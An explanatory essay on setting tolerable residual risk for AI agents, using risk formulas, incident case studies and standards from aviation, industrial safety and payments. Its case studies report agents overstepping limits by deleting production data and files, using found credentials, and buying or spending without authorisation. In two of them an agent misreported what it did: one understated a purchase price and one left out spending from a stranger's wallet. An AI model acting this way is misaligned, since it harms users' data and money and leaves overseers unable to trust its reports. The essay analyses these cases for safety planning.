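# How much residual risk an AI agent should accept in routine tasks

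## What residual risk means when an AI agent acts

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act on computers or services, often for many steps without a person approving each one. Agents edit code, delete files, send messages and make payments, and a mistake in any of these can do serious harm. Backups, narrow permissions and automatic checks reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Safety engineers call the remaining risk residual risk. Anyone who lets an agent work unattended has accepted some of it, usually without estimating how much.

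An ordinary request can hide such a risk. A user asked Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and programmers keep some branches on their own machines and others on a server the whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this case from Anthropic's internal incident log. Programmers routinely delete stale branches, so the command would not have looked odd to anyone watching.

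The natural unit for counting risk here is the action, meaning one tool call with an effect, such as a shell command, a file deletion or a payment. Listing the branches doesn't count because it changed nothing, but deleting them does. How bad the deletion was depends on its reversibility, which means whether someone can fully undo the effect, with how much effort and within what time. In git, the usual system for managing branches, a deletion removes the branch's name, while the work itself often survives for a while in a colleague's copy or on the server. A team that notices the same afternoon can probably restore everything in minutes, but after three months there may be nothing left to restore. Anthropic classes the deletion as irreversible, which seems the right way to err when the agent cannot tell who holds a copy.

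Irreversible actions appear to be a small minority. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public interface and classified 0.8% of them, about 8,000, as irreversible. The figure is rough because a Claude model classified each call without seeing the rest of the session. The company's example is an email to a customer, which can't be unsent but seldom causes serious harm. Serious harm therefore needs a separate definition, as a loss above a severity threshold set in advance. One example is the permanent loss of a production database, which holds the live data a business runs on.

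### Probability and severity together

The term "residual risk" comes from safety engineering. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains after measures to reduce it. Tolerable risk is the level people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so a safe product still carries some risk. The guide advises against using the words "safe" and "safety" where they add no information, because readers tend to take them as a guarantee.

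Residual risk also depends on whose precautions are counted. IEC's vocabulary entry *residual risk* (2013) separates the risk left after the designer's precautions from the risk left after the user's. A company that sells an agent can account for the first, but it doesn't control whether the customer keeps backups or has given the agent the password to the production database.

An estimate of residual risk has to show both probability and severity. Suppose one action has a 1 in 10 chance of wasting $100 of work, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying data worth $1 million. Each has an expected loss of $10. A small firm can absorb many $100 losses but may not survive losing $1 million, so a limit based only on expected loss would miss what the owner cares about most.

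Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, break the average down further, adapting a formula banks use for loans. Expected harm is roughly the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its "blast radius", the number of records, accounts or dollars the action can reach. Reversibility enters through severity:

severity = magnitude × (1 − ψ)

where ψ is the chance that someone detects the harm in time, multiplied by the chance that they can then repair it. If a team would notice a deleted branch in time 90% of the time, and could restore it in 80% of those cases (invented figures again), ψ is 0.72 and 28% of the damage stands on average. For a truly irreversible action ψ is zero, and watching the agent more closely afterwards does nothing for severity.

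Multiplying averages in this way can understate the expected loss, as the two researchers, both at the US Federal Reserve, show by simulation. An attack on an agent tends to make harmful actions more likely, harder to detect and wider in reach at the same time. In the researchers' simulated customer-service sessions, multiplying the separate averages gave an expected loss of $838, while the true average was $1,775. They chose the parameters for illustration, so the direction of the error is more informative than its size.

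Many severity scales include reversibility. The risk lexicon of OPSS, the British product safety regulator, categorizes injuries partly by whether the person can recover. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades agents' actions from 0, a fully reversible change confined to the user's workspace, to 10, irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7.

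### Why the risk cannot be zero

ISO/IEC's guide states that all products include hazards and so carry some residual risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the example of a nuclear plant, whose operation always involves some chance of a radiological spill. An agent that tidies a code repository also carries residual risk, because the permission that lets it delete the right branch also lets it delete the wrong one. Removing that permission would remove the hazard, but the agent could no longer do the useful work of deleting branches.

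Less drastic measures also leave some risk. Anthropic describes three options its users had. They could run the agent in a sandbox, which limits the files, networks and accounts the agent's commands can reach, but they then had to configure each new capability, and tasks that required network access broke the isolation. They could approve every action by hand, but people get tired of approving and stop reading the requests. Or they could turn the checks off. Auto mode, Anthropic's compromise, uses a separate model (an action classifier) to allow or block proposed actions in the user's place. Anthropic told users at its launch to "stay aware of residual risk", and when it made auto mode the default in August 2026, it repeated that the mode does not eliminate risk.

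Only an agent that cannot change anything would carry no risk, so the useful question is how much risk the benefit justifies. The answer changes over time. ISO/IEC recommends reviewing the tolerable level of risk whenever new technology or knowledge makes further reduction affordable, which happens every few months with agents.

### Small chances over many actions

A 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm looks negligible for a single action, and some people would leave it out of the decision altogether (a de minimis threshold). Agents rarely take a single action, though. If each action causes serious harm with probability p, it passes without harm with probability 1 − p. If the actions are independent, n of them all pass without harm with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one serious harm is therefore

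1 − (1 − p)^n

The probabilities per action below are invented for illustration.

| Chance of serious harm per action | 100 actions | 10,000 actions | 1,000,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | almost certain |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

When the chance of at least one harm is small, it is close to n times p, which is why the 1% entries are so close to round numbers. The approximation becomes inaccurate as n times p approaches 1. Ten thousand actions at 1 in 10,000 produce one harm on average, but the chance of at least one is 63%, because some runs have none and others have several. Nagaraj and Lee use the same formula for the steps an agent takes before anyone reviews its work. They describe the risk as growing faster than the number of steps, but under the formula, doubling the steps slightly less than doubles the chance of harm.

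A language model that rarely gives a harmful answer can still give one if asked enough times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models that had been trained to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when only its most likely answer was counted. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. These small models only wrote text and used no tools, so the percentages do not carry over to agents, but short tests can miss rare failures in agents too. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model can look safe in a small trial and still produce dangerous output once it is in a product that handles billions of requests.

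Both papers also undermine the idea of a single fixed p. Jones and colleagues treat the probability as a property of each query, and Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could shift it by orders of magnitude. With unequal probabilities the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and when all of them are small, the result depends almost entirely on their sum. A few risky actions can therefore account for most of the risk. If 9,900 of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmless and the other 100 each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is still nearly 10%, and almost any effort spent on the 9,900 is wasted.

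### Four causes of dangerous actions

Independence is the other assumption in the formula, and whether it holds depends on why an agent goes wrong. Anthropic distinguishes four causes:

- Overeager behaviour: the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a password it happened to find.
- Honest mistakes: the agent misjudges what an action will affect, and takes a shared resource for a test copy.
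- Prompt injection: instructions that an attacker has planted in a file, web page or tool output turn the agent to the attacker's purpose.
- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own.

The categories overlap. Anthropic attributes the deleted branches to overeagerness, but an agent that misread "branches" to include the team's could equally be called honestly mistaken. The last category, misaligned models, has also become harder to keep separate. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that it did not see misaligned models in practice. In April 2026 it reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had, in its view, no dangerous coherent goals, but had shown a willingness to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, which sounds much like a more extreme form of overeagerness. Case studies it published in July 2026 include models acting on a motivation of their own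 against the user's instructions.

Prompt injection is the hardest of the four to account for in the arithmetic. Slips may occur at a roughly steady rate, but an attacker chooses when to act and can send the same planted text to every agent that will read it.

### Many copies of one model

Suppose 10,000 people each have the same model take one action, with a 1 in 10,000 chance (an invented figure) of serious harm, such as losing their data. If the failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one person is harmed, and usually only one or two are. If instead a single flaw affects either every copy or none, the chance of any harm falls to 1 in 10,000, but all 10,000 people would lose their data on the same day. The average number of people harmed is one in both cases. A limit only on the chance of at least one serious harm would be easier to meet in the second case, which is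 a good reason to also limit how much harm can happen at once.

Real failures fall somewhere in between. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as saying that GPT-5.6 had deleted files belonging to a handful of users, most commonly through the same confusion over a temporary folder. Nagaraj and Lee estimated the financial effect of linked failures in a simulated fleet of 256 agents. To cover losses at the 99% level, independent agents needed a reserve of $153 each, while agents sharing one model needed $782 each. The parameters are again illustrative, and the result depends on how strongly linked the failures are assumed to be.

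In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write the same program from one specification, varying the agent, the model and the programming language. They then ran a million random inputs through the 48 versions that passed a screening test. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures traced back to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. These were bugs in finished programs, not dangerous actions, but an instruction like "clean up old branches" is also ambiguous, and different agents seem likely to misread it in the same way. Diversity still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million inputs to 131 when three versions voted.

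Changing supplier may reduce shared errors less than one would hope. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than those of two weak models from the same company. The paper leaves open whether this holds outside finance. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It ran models many times on the same tasks and split their errors into a systematic part, which recurs in every run, and a random part, which does not. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the random share became. Errors on long tasks may therefore be closer to independent than errors on short ones. However, the models tested date from 2025, and a smaller systematic share can still mean many identical failures.

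Checking is also less effective when the checker and the agent tend to make the same mistakes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same base model can fail simultaneously on the same inputs, so a second agent adds less protection than it appears to. Auto mode has this weakness to some degree, because one Claude model checks the actions of another. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they cannot sway it, but this does not help if both models fail to recognize the same danger. In that case, multiplying the agent's error rate by the classifier's miss rate (the share of dangerous actions it lets through) would underestimate the residual risk.

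Someone setting a limit on residual risk starts by listing the serious harms that the agent's routine tasks could cause. They then choose a tolerable level for those harms and decide who may accept it and which risks are small enough to ignore. Next, they use sandboxes, backups and narrow permissions to contain the harm. They do this before estimating the risk of each kind of action, because an earlier estimate would describe a system without those safeguards. They can then divide the total tolerable risk among actions as a risk budget and write rules for when the agent proceeds, asks or stops. The last steps are to train the agent to keep to the limit and to audit whether it does.

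## Listing the serious harms that routine tasks can cause

A list of serious harms is easiest to start from recorded incidents. The damage often comes from a combination nobody would have thought to list, such as a password for managing web addresses that can also delete a database. A useful record of each incident includes the task the user set, the action the agent took, the wrong assumption behind it, how much could be recovered, and who reported it. The source matters because most reports come from the person who lost the data or the company whose product deleted it, and news coverage mostly repeats one or the other.

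### Three deletions

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026) how a coding agent deleted the company's production database. On 24 April, the agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a login that didn't match, and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It did this with a token, a password for programs, that it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's team had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it also permitted deletions. The agent sent one command, Railway's system didn't require confirmation, and the database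 was gone within nine seconds. The backups were deleted too, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, advised caution about details that come from the chatbot. That seems right, since a model can produce a plausible account of its mistake even if the account is false. The command itself is better supported, because Abdelwahab's post for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces it.

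On Saturday Crane had only a three-month-old backup, and customers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. By Monday Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's web dashboard had always allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the method the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that method.

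The July 2026 losses involved Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) collects three reports. Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, lost nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task. Bruno Lemos, a developer, lost a production database after the agent ran "destructive integration tests" that he hadn't asked for. Another developer, Joey Kudish, said the agent had deleted files it should have left alone.

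In the statement Willison quotes, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, described a confusion over a temporary folder. The model tried to redirect HOME, a setting that tells programs where to find the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder. It then deleted the personal folder by mistake, presumably because it treated HOME as now referring to the temporary one. This mostly happened when users had given Codex full access and turned off the sandbox that would have confined it. The explanation fits what happened to Shumer's Mac. It fits Lemos's database less well, because deleting a personal folder doesn't normally empty a production database. In that case, the agent may have mistaken the live database for a test one, but that is a guess.

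The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reported that two developers' files were irreversibly deleted. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reported that OpenAI had promised a full post-mortem within days. A machine-written digest, Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, later listed three fixes: an instruction not to reuse system settings such as HOME, stricter automatic checks on risky deletions, and more safety training. Sottiaux's few sentences are better evidence of the cause than the digest, although they come from OpenAI, whose product deleted the files.

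The third case has the weakest source. In a Reddit post that they later removed, an unnamed developer wrote that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported the claim on 25 September 2026. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* relies on TechRadar, so the two articles amount to one source. By this account, the developer had asked the agent to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. Most of the work went well, but one job involved rebuilding a testing environment that contained junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another folder. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted the files it found there. It also damaged the project's git repository so badly that the file history was unrecoverable,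 and readers on Reddit criticized the lack of a remote backup.

In all three cases the agent seems to have been targeting something disposable (a staging volume, a temporary folder or a test environment), but the name or path it used led to something valuable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published days before the Codex reports, describes a similar substitution inside the company. A user had authorized the deletion of three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find them, so it cleaned up machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost. The list of harms should therefore cover valuable data that an agent could delete by getting a name wrong during a routine deletion, as well as valuable data that someone might ask it to delete.

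Speed matters as well. The files were disappearing at roughly 470 a second, so a developer watching the screen would have lost thousands before reaching for the keyboard.

### Payments nobody approved

In *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), a Washington Post columnist describes asking Operator, an early OpenAI agent with its own web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He had logged it in to grocery delivery services, which let it use his saved credit cards. Operator apparently treated buying the eggs as part of the task. It bought a dozen for $31.43 without asking, then reported the total as $19.68. OpenAI's rules required Operator to get the user's confirmation before any purchase, and the company conceded that it had made a mistake.

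On 26 June 2026, someone at OpenAI asked an internal research model to get a crypto trading app running on a test version of the Ethereum network, which required fees in test tokens that have little real value. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how the model, after failing to get free tokens, wrote a script to check 362 wallets whose recovery phrases (in effect, passwords) were public, found one with enough tokens, and spent from it. According to its logs, the model considered whether it had permission and concluded that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens were worthless. It left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI found out three months later during an audit of earlier runs.

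Almost no money changed hands in that case, but a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde lost about $441,000, according to OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organization's incident monitor. The bot misread a social media user's plea for a small donation and sent its entire holding of a memecoin. Blockchain transfers are irreversible, so getting the money back depends on the goodwill of whoever received it.

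### From incidents to a list

Near misses belong on the list too, since the harm would have been the same had a safeguard failed. Anthropic describes three actions that its auto mode blocked inside the company. In one, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (units of running software) and had queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In the third, Claude received a request for read-only access to billing and chose a role with full administrative control.

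Removing the particulars from these cases gives a first list:

| Routine task | Serious harm | What decides whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean up files or rebuild a test environment | Deletion spreads to live files and their history | A copy on another machine |
| Repair a test or staging system | Loss of the production database | Backups stored apart from it, or a delay before deletion |
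| Buy something or send money | Unapproved payment, wrong amount or someone else's account | The payment method and the recipient |
| Stop processes or remove machines | Loss of other people's running work | Whether they had saved it |
| Share a report or upload code | Publication of confidential material | Often nothing, once an outsider has a copy |
| Set up access for a colleague | Control of systems the colleague should not reach | How soon someone notices, and what happened meanwhile |

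Adapting the list to a particular agent requires checking everything the agent can reach, which may be far more than its tasks require. A list based on PocketOS's task descriptions would have included "work in staging" but not the production database. The risk came from a token in an unrelated file, and the people who made the token didn't know what it could do. Each password, token and saved card therefore needs its own check for the worst thing someone could do with it. This may require running a test or asking the provider, because it is hard to tell from a token's name what it can do.

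### Grading severity

Some harms on the list will be too small to count as serious, and a severity scale helps identify them. Two AI companies have published such scales for their agents' actions, but the scales measure different things.

OpenAI's scale runs from 0 to 4. The system card defines level 3 as misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". Its examples include deleting data from cloud storage without approval, disabling monitoring systems and uploading potentially sensitive data to unapproved services. Level 4 applies only when the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI says that only artificial tests have ever triggered it. The scale grades conduct, so the size of the loss matters only through its effect on how strongly the user would object. An accidental deletion would not reach level 4 however much it destroyed.

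Anthropic rates the harm of an action on a 0–10 scale. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting production rows scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A separate 0–10 scale measures how explicitly the user asked for the action, which distinguishes an agent that deletes a database on the user's orders from one that deletes it unasked.

The harm scale is more useful for setting a limit on residual risk, because the limit concerns losses. The incident grades below use this scale. They are illustrative, and neither company assigned them.

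| Incident | Plausible grades (0–10) | Where graders could disagree |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | 6–9 | Whether the later recovery counts |
| Shumer's home folder | 4–7 | Whether one person's computer compares with a production system |
| Lemos's database | 7–9 | How much of the business depended on it |
| 48,218 project files | 5–8 | Whether one developer's project, history included, is production |
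| Lobstar Wilde's transfer | 6–9 | Whether a memecoin's market price measures a real loss |
| Test-token wallet | 1–5 | Whether using a stranger's account is a harm in itself |
| Operator's eggs | 1–2 | Very little |

If the threshold for serious harm is 7, graders would agree about Lemos's database, the eggs and the wallet, but disagree about the other four cases. Anything that could plausibly reach the threshold should go on the list, because leaving out a serious harm is worse than including a doubtful one.

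The hardest of these disagreements is over PocketOS. A grader who knew the outcome might give it a 6, for a bad weekend and some lost bookings. A 9 would have been reasonable on the Saturday, when the backup was three months old and Railway had not answered. The Saturday grade is better for planning, because a company can count only on recovery it has arranged or tested in advance. Crane could not have known that Railway could restore the data.

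The choice of scale can also reverse the ranking of two incidents. The wallet case cost almost nothing, yet a model that spends from a stranger's account and leaves it out of its report could well reach OpenAI's level 3. Deleting the home folders did far more damage, but Sottiaux called it an "honest mistake", and a strict grader might not count one as misaligned behaviour. Another grader could disagree, because OpenAI's own description of misalignment includes carelessness with destructive actions. Cases like the wallet one are still worth recording separately as a warning, because the same reasoning applied to a funded account would be expensive.

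### Why incident counts give no rate

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved, but this count doesn't measure how often agents go wrong. That would require dividing the number of harmful actions by the number of all actions, and nobody knows the total number of actions for all the agents in use. Cyera also has a commercial interest in a large count because it sells security products for AI agents.

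The first number is unreliable too, because it depends heavily on who notices an incident and chooses to report it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organization METR, shows how much selection can go into even a careful collection. Of its 44 incidents, 18 are the ones METR's staff found most interesting from their own tests. Another 21 come from Anthropic's published system cards, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more. METR includes only deliberate actions against the user's intentions, so accidentally deleting a home folder wouldn't qualify. METR also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

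Companies do keep some incidents private. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. The admission came a day after outside researchers published a report on the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki, which could count as one incident or 17,000 depending on the convention used. The OECD monitor made a similar counting choice when it put several developers' losses into one entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*.

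Some reports may not belong in a count of harms. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user said that the Documents folder on a friend's Mac emptied on the day Codex was first installed. The timing is evidence that Codex was responsible, but Codex was running in a sandbox limited to its own subfolder, and its log showed no command that deleted or moved the Documents folder. Someone compiling the count could be wrong either to include the case or to leave it out.

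Cyera's count of 188 cases is equally consistent with very different rates, as a calculation with invented figures shows. If the 188 cases were a tenth of the true total, and agents had taken a trillion actions, the rate would be about 1 in 530 million actions. If they were a thousandth of the total, and agents had taken a billion actions, it would be about 1 in 5,300. Over 10,000 actions, the chance of at least one case would be about 0.002% at the first rate and 85% at the second.

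Changes in the number of reported incidents are also hard to interpret. Twice as many reports in a year could mean that agents have become more dangerous, that twice as many people use them, or that journalists have become more interested. Comparisons between products can mislead because a widely used agent will produce more incidents than a rarely used one with the same failure rate. Estimating a failure rate requires a log of every action by a known set of agents, including the harmless actions, and a consistent way of grading them.

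## Choosing a tolerable level of risk

Once the serious harms are listed, someone has to decide how often each may happen. Other fields have made such decisions for decades. Five of their practices, from British workplace safety, industrial control systems, aircraft design, web services and European payments, define "safe enough" with a number. These numbers differ by many orders of magnitude, partly because some measure deaths and others measure failed web requests or stolen euros. Any of them would be meaningless for an agent without its unit.

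### Deaths per year

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three regions. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from 2001, calls them unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. For one person's risk of death, the guideline boundaries are:

- 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, above which the risk is unacceptable
- 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them, above which it is also unacceptable
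- 1 in a million a year for both groups, below which the risk is broadly acceptable

The upper limits rarely affect decisions. In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, far below the limit for workers. HSE also considers the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at one major industrial site intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit comes from the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. It therefore reflects a political decision about one place, and HSE warns that it may not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam.

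The middle region requires the most judgement, because a risk there must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes the test from a 1949 court case, Edwards v. National Coal Board. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 clearly would not.

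HSE has no formula for the cases in between. Its nuclear division starts from rules of thumb given to a public inquiry in 1987, which allow costs to reach 3 times the benefits for risks to workers, 2 times for low risks to the public and 10 times for high ones. Suppose a delay on deletions would cost a company $5,000 a year in lost time and reduce its expected losses by $2,000 (invented figures). The delay would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but with a factor of 3 the company should adopt it because the cost is below $6,000.

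HSE expects employers to follow established good practice before doing this arithmetic, and regardless of their risk estimates. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the machine must have one however briefly it runs. Keeping backups apart from the database is established practice in software, so a company that followed HSE's approach would need separate backups even if it thought an agent was very unlikely to delete the database.

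### Failures per demand and per hour

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as a controller that closes a valve when the pressure gets too high. It grades the reliability of each function by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A function that rarely has to act gets a limit per demand, meaning per occasion when someone needs it to work. A function that acts often or continuously gets a limit per hour. PR electronics, a company that sells industrial electronics, lists these ranges:

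| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

An action classifier fits the per-demand column. Each dangerous action is a demand, and the miss rate is the chance of failure. A classifier that missed 1 dangerous action in 20 (an invented figure) would fall within the range for SIL 1. The expected harm also depends on how often the agent attempts dangerous actions. On average, one gets past this classifier every 20 years if the agent attempts one a year, and five get past every year if it attempts 100.

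A classifier with the required miss rate still wouldn't qualify for the level, because the standard also covers systematic faults, such as mistakes in the software or its specification. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". Developers follow a long list of design and testing requirements instead of measuring that probability, and can then claim to have met the target.

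Most of an agent's mistakes are more like systematic faults than failures caused by worn-out parts. When Codex deleted users' home folders, the model had misused a setting, and it could do so again under similar conditions until OpenAI changed something. An agent's failure rate also changes with its tasks and with each new version of the model, so a rate measured last month may not apply next month.

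Two other parts of the standard are worth copying. First, IEC caps the reliability that anyone can claim for a single complex system at 1 failure in 100,000 demands or 1 in a billion hours, on the grounds that nobody can currently do better. A similar cap for agents would prevent a company from meeting a strict limit just by claiming an implausibly low failure rate. Second, in a draft of the standard, IEC (1997) has operators log every demand and failure, and request a modification if there are more failures than predicted. Any modification that affects safety sends the system back to an earlier stage of assessment. A new model version seems to count as such a modification, so an agent's assessment could expire every few months.

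### Probability and severity in aircraft

FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on certifying large airplanes, gives a different limit for each level of severity:

| Class of failure | Worst effect on people aboard | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
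| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | About 1 in 1 billion |

The limits apply to each type of failure separately and are averages over all the hours that all airplanes of one model will fly. The limit for minor failures is only a reference, and manufacturers don't have to prove that they meet it.

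The last figure looks like the product of a deep calculation, but its origin is simple. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about 1 per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They then assumed that an airplane had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure, and divided the total equally:

1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

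The method started from a safety record that people already accepted, and the FAA has kept the result because airplanes built to it have proved acceptably safe. Nobody has a comparable record for agents yet, but a company that knows how often its own staff lose data could start from that rate.

The guidance also has rules that don't depend on probability, which may be more useful for agents than its probability limits. One is that no single failure must be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA counts any set of failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. PocketOS would have broken this rule before the agent did anything, because one command could delete both the database and its backups. If an agent and a classifier were built on the same model, their failures would also count as one unless someone showed that they rarely make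 the same mistake.

Under another rule, if a failure matters only during certain phases of flight, such as landing, the manufacturer must meet the limit for those phases and can't average the risk over the whole flight. An agent's developer could similarly make the risk look smaller by counting every harmless edit as an action. A limit on wrongful deletions should therefore be set as a share of all deletions.

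The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew errors. Aircraft manufacturers can rely on the crew to respond to a failure if the task is reasonable and the warning is clear. Otherwise, they have to change the design. An agent that decides which database to delete is more like a crew member than a pump, which is a strong reason not to apply the billion-to-one figure to it. The guidance also excludes sabotage from the external events that manufacturers analyse, so it offers no model for prompt injection.

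### Error budgets

Site reliability engineering, Google's method for running large web services, allows a set amount of failure. A team sets a target, such as answering 99.9% of requests correctly over four weeks. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget. If the service receives a million requests in that time, 1,000 of them may fail. A faulty update that causes 400 failures leaves 600 for the rest of the period. While some of the budget is left, the team can keep releasing new features. When it runs out, the team typically stops all releases except urgent fixes until the service meets its target again.

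Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) presents the error budget as a way to settle arguments between developers, who want to release quickly, and operators, who want stability. The same argument arises between people who want agents to work unattended and people who would have to restore lost data. A company could let its agents skip approvals while the number of minor mistakes stays within the budget, and require approvals again when the number exceeds it.

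The method suits small mistakes that someone can undo. One failed web request does about as much harm as another, and the user can usually try again, but losing a production database does far more harm than misnaming a file. Rare harms are also hard to budget by counting. A company that tolerates one lost database in 1,000 years would get no warning from the count before the first loss. It would have to budget estimated probabilities, which may be wrong, or count near misses, such as attempts to delete live data that a safeguard blocked.

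### Fraud rates in European payments

EU law requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments, which means that customers prove their identity in two independent ways, such as a password and a phone. Delegated Regulation 2018/389 lets a payment provider skip this check for online payments that it judges low-risk. The largest payment it can exempt depends on its fraud rate:

| Payments up to | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for bank transfers |
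|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

For cards, the permitted fraud rate falls 13-fold as the payment rises fivefold, so the regulation is stricter about large payments than it would need to be to keep the expected loss constant. For bank transfers, the permitted rate starts much lower but falls only threefold.

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments of the same type, over a rolling 90 days. Fraud counts even if the provider recovers the money. By that rule, the PocketOS deletion would count in full, although Railway later restored the data. A provider whose rate exceeds the limit must tell its regulator immediately. If the rate stays above the limit for two consecutive quarters, the provider loses the exemption until it has had one quarter at or below the limit.

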